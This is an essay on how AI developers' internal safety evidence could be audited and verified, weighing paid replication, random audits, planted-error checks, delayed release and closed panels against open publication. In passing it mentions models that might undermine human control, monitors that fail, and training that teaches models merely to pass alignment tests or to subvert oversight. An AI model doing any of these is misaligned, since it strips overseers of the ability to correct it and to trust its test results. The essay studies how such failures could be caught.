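In paid replication, a fund pays an independent team to repeat a result. This would make up for the lack of volunteers, and the small-model experiments are cheap enough to repeat routinely. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A replication team would find lucky scores, missing steps and methods that work on only one model. It would not find a bad benchmark, because it would get the same misleading score. The fund would have to pay the same whatever the outcome, or replicators would have a reason to prefer one. It's also unclear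 who should choose which results to repeat. A developer would offer its most solid ones, while replicators might pick those most likely to fail.

Random audits avoid the problem of choosing which studies to examine. Suppose a developer's agents complete 2,000 studies that it doesn't publish, and auditors examine 50 of them, drawn at random. If 5% of the studies are seriously flawed and the auditors recognise every flaw they see, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one flawed study. If they recognise only half of the flawed studies, the chance is 72%. If only ten of the 2,000 are flawed, even perfect auditors have just a 22% chance. Random audits are therefore good for estimating how common errors are, but poor at finding a rare, important error. Auditors should always examine the studies behind a major decision, and sample the rest at random.

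The lottery needs a complete list of studies, but the developer keeps that list and could leave out an embarrassing study or count ten failed attempts as one. In the August study, each agent's short paper was frozen under a permanent identifier before the agent saw any results. If a developer sent such identifiers to an outside body every day, it could not quietly drop a study later. Auditors could also use the lottery to select a random sample of redactions and check whether the developer's stated reason applied.

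An organiser could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in a collection of studies. Suppose embedded evaluators find 12 of 40 planted errors (30%), along with 9 natural ones. If natural errors are equally hard to find, there were about 9/0.3 = 30 of them, and about 21 remain. Without the planted errors, the evaluators might have taken their 9 finds as a sign of thoroughness. The estimate is too low if AI agents make errors that the people planting errors would never think of. Giving the same collection to outside readers would show whether they catch different errors, which no study has yet measured for this kind of research. The organiser must also make sure that nobody uses the altered studies in a real safety decision.

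Delayed release suits tests and repaired jailbreaks, but a delay can easily be too long for safety assessments. If a developer builds a new model every four months and publishes its evidence after a year, three successors will already have depended on work that the public has never seen. Commercial secrets lose their value quickly when research speeds up, so developers could accept shorter delays than before. Waiting a year does not make it safer to release a training method that still makes models more capable. The developer can publish a hash of the withheld material at the start, so that readers can later confirm that nobody has altered it, though not that it is complete.

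### The case for a mainly closed system

The most useful evidence for judging a developer's safety is often the most damaging for it to publish. Unreleased models, training logs and records of internal use would reveal how Anthropic's monitors fail or why its research is speeding up, and six people working inside the company can read them. A system that accepted only published evidence would lack this material, because developers would not publish it.

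A panel can also question employees, ask for another experiment and raise objections before the developer relies on a result. Volunteers seldom read even ordinary papers, and the public would probably read the logs of 1,601 experiments even less. Those who did might report more false alarms than a small safety team could sort through.

Confidentiality can make developers more candid. Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of its August report that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two, but didn't do so in the public version. If Anthropic had known that every draft would be public, it might have used the cautious public wording in both, and METR would have had nothing to compare. Publishing every draft could therefore make the drafts less informative.

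This case depends on having a panel that the developer can't choose, limit or dismiss at will. It also assumes the panel knows what a good safety argument looks like.

### The case for a mainly open system

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) challenges that assumption. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because the rules of accounting are settled. But the science of losing control of AI systems is very young, and there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if outsiders have to rely on the opaque judgement of a few experts.

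Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute each one and report publicly, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo Research is testing the claim that training did not reward models for subverting oversight. If such claims were published, outsiders could object that a claim is too weak or that the proposed evidence couldn't support it. Without seeing the evidence, though, they couldn't judge whether the evaluators had interpreted it correctly.

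Openness would help most where the experts are unsure. METR and Anthropic found several possible interpretations of the same internal data, and an economist or a historian of technology might have ruled one of them out. The members of a small panel from a small field probably share some assumptions, and they can't disclose the ones they haven't noticed. Publication also lets people judge the panel. If METR's estimate of two is wrong, readers of the redacted report have little chance of finding out why.

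Publishing all the acceleration data might help other developers move faster, which could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Defenders of openness can reply that partial publication is usually possible. Anthropic could have released some of the series as percentages of their starting values, rounded the figures, or published them several months late. At present, only Anthropic and a few people at METR have seen enough to determine whether a rounded series would still reveal anything useful to a rival.
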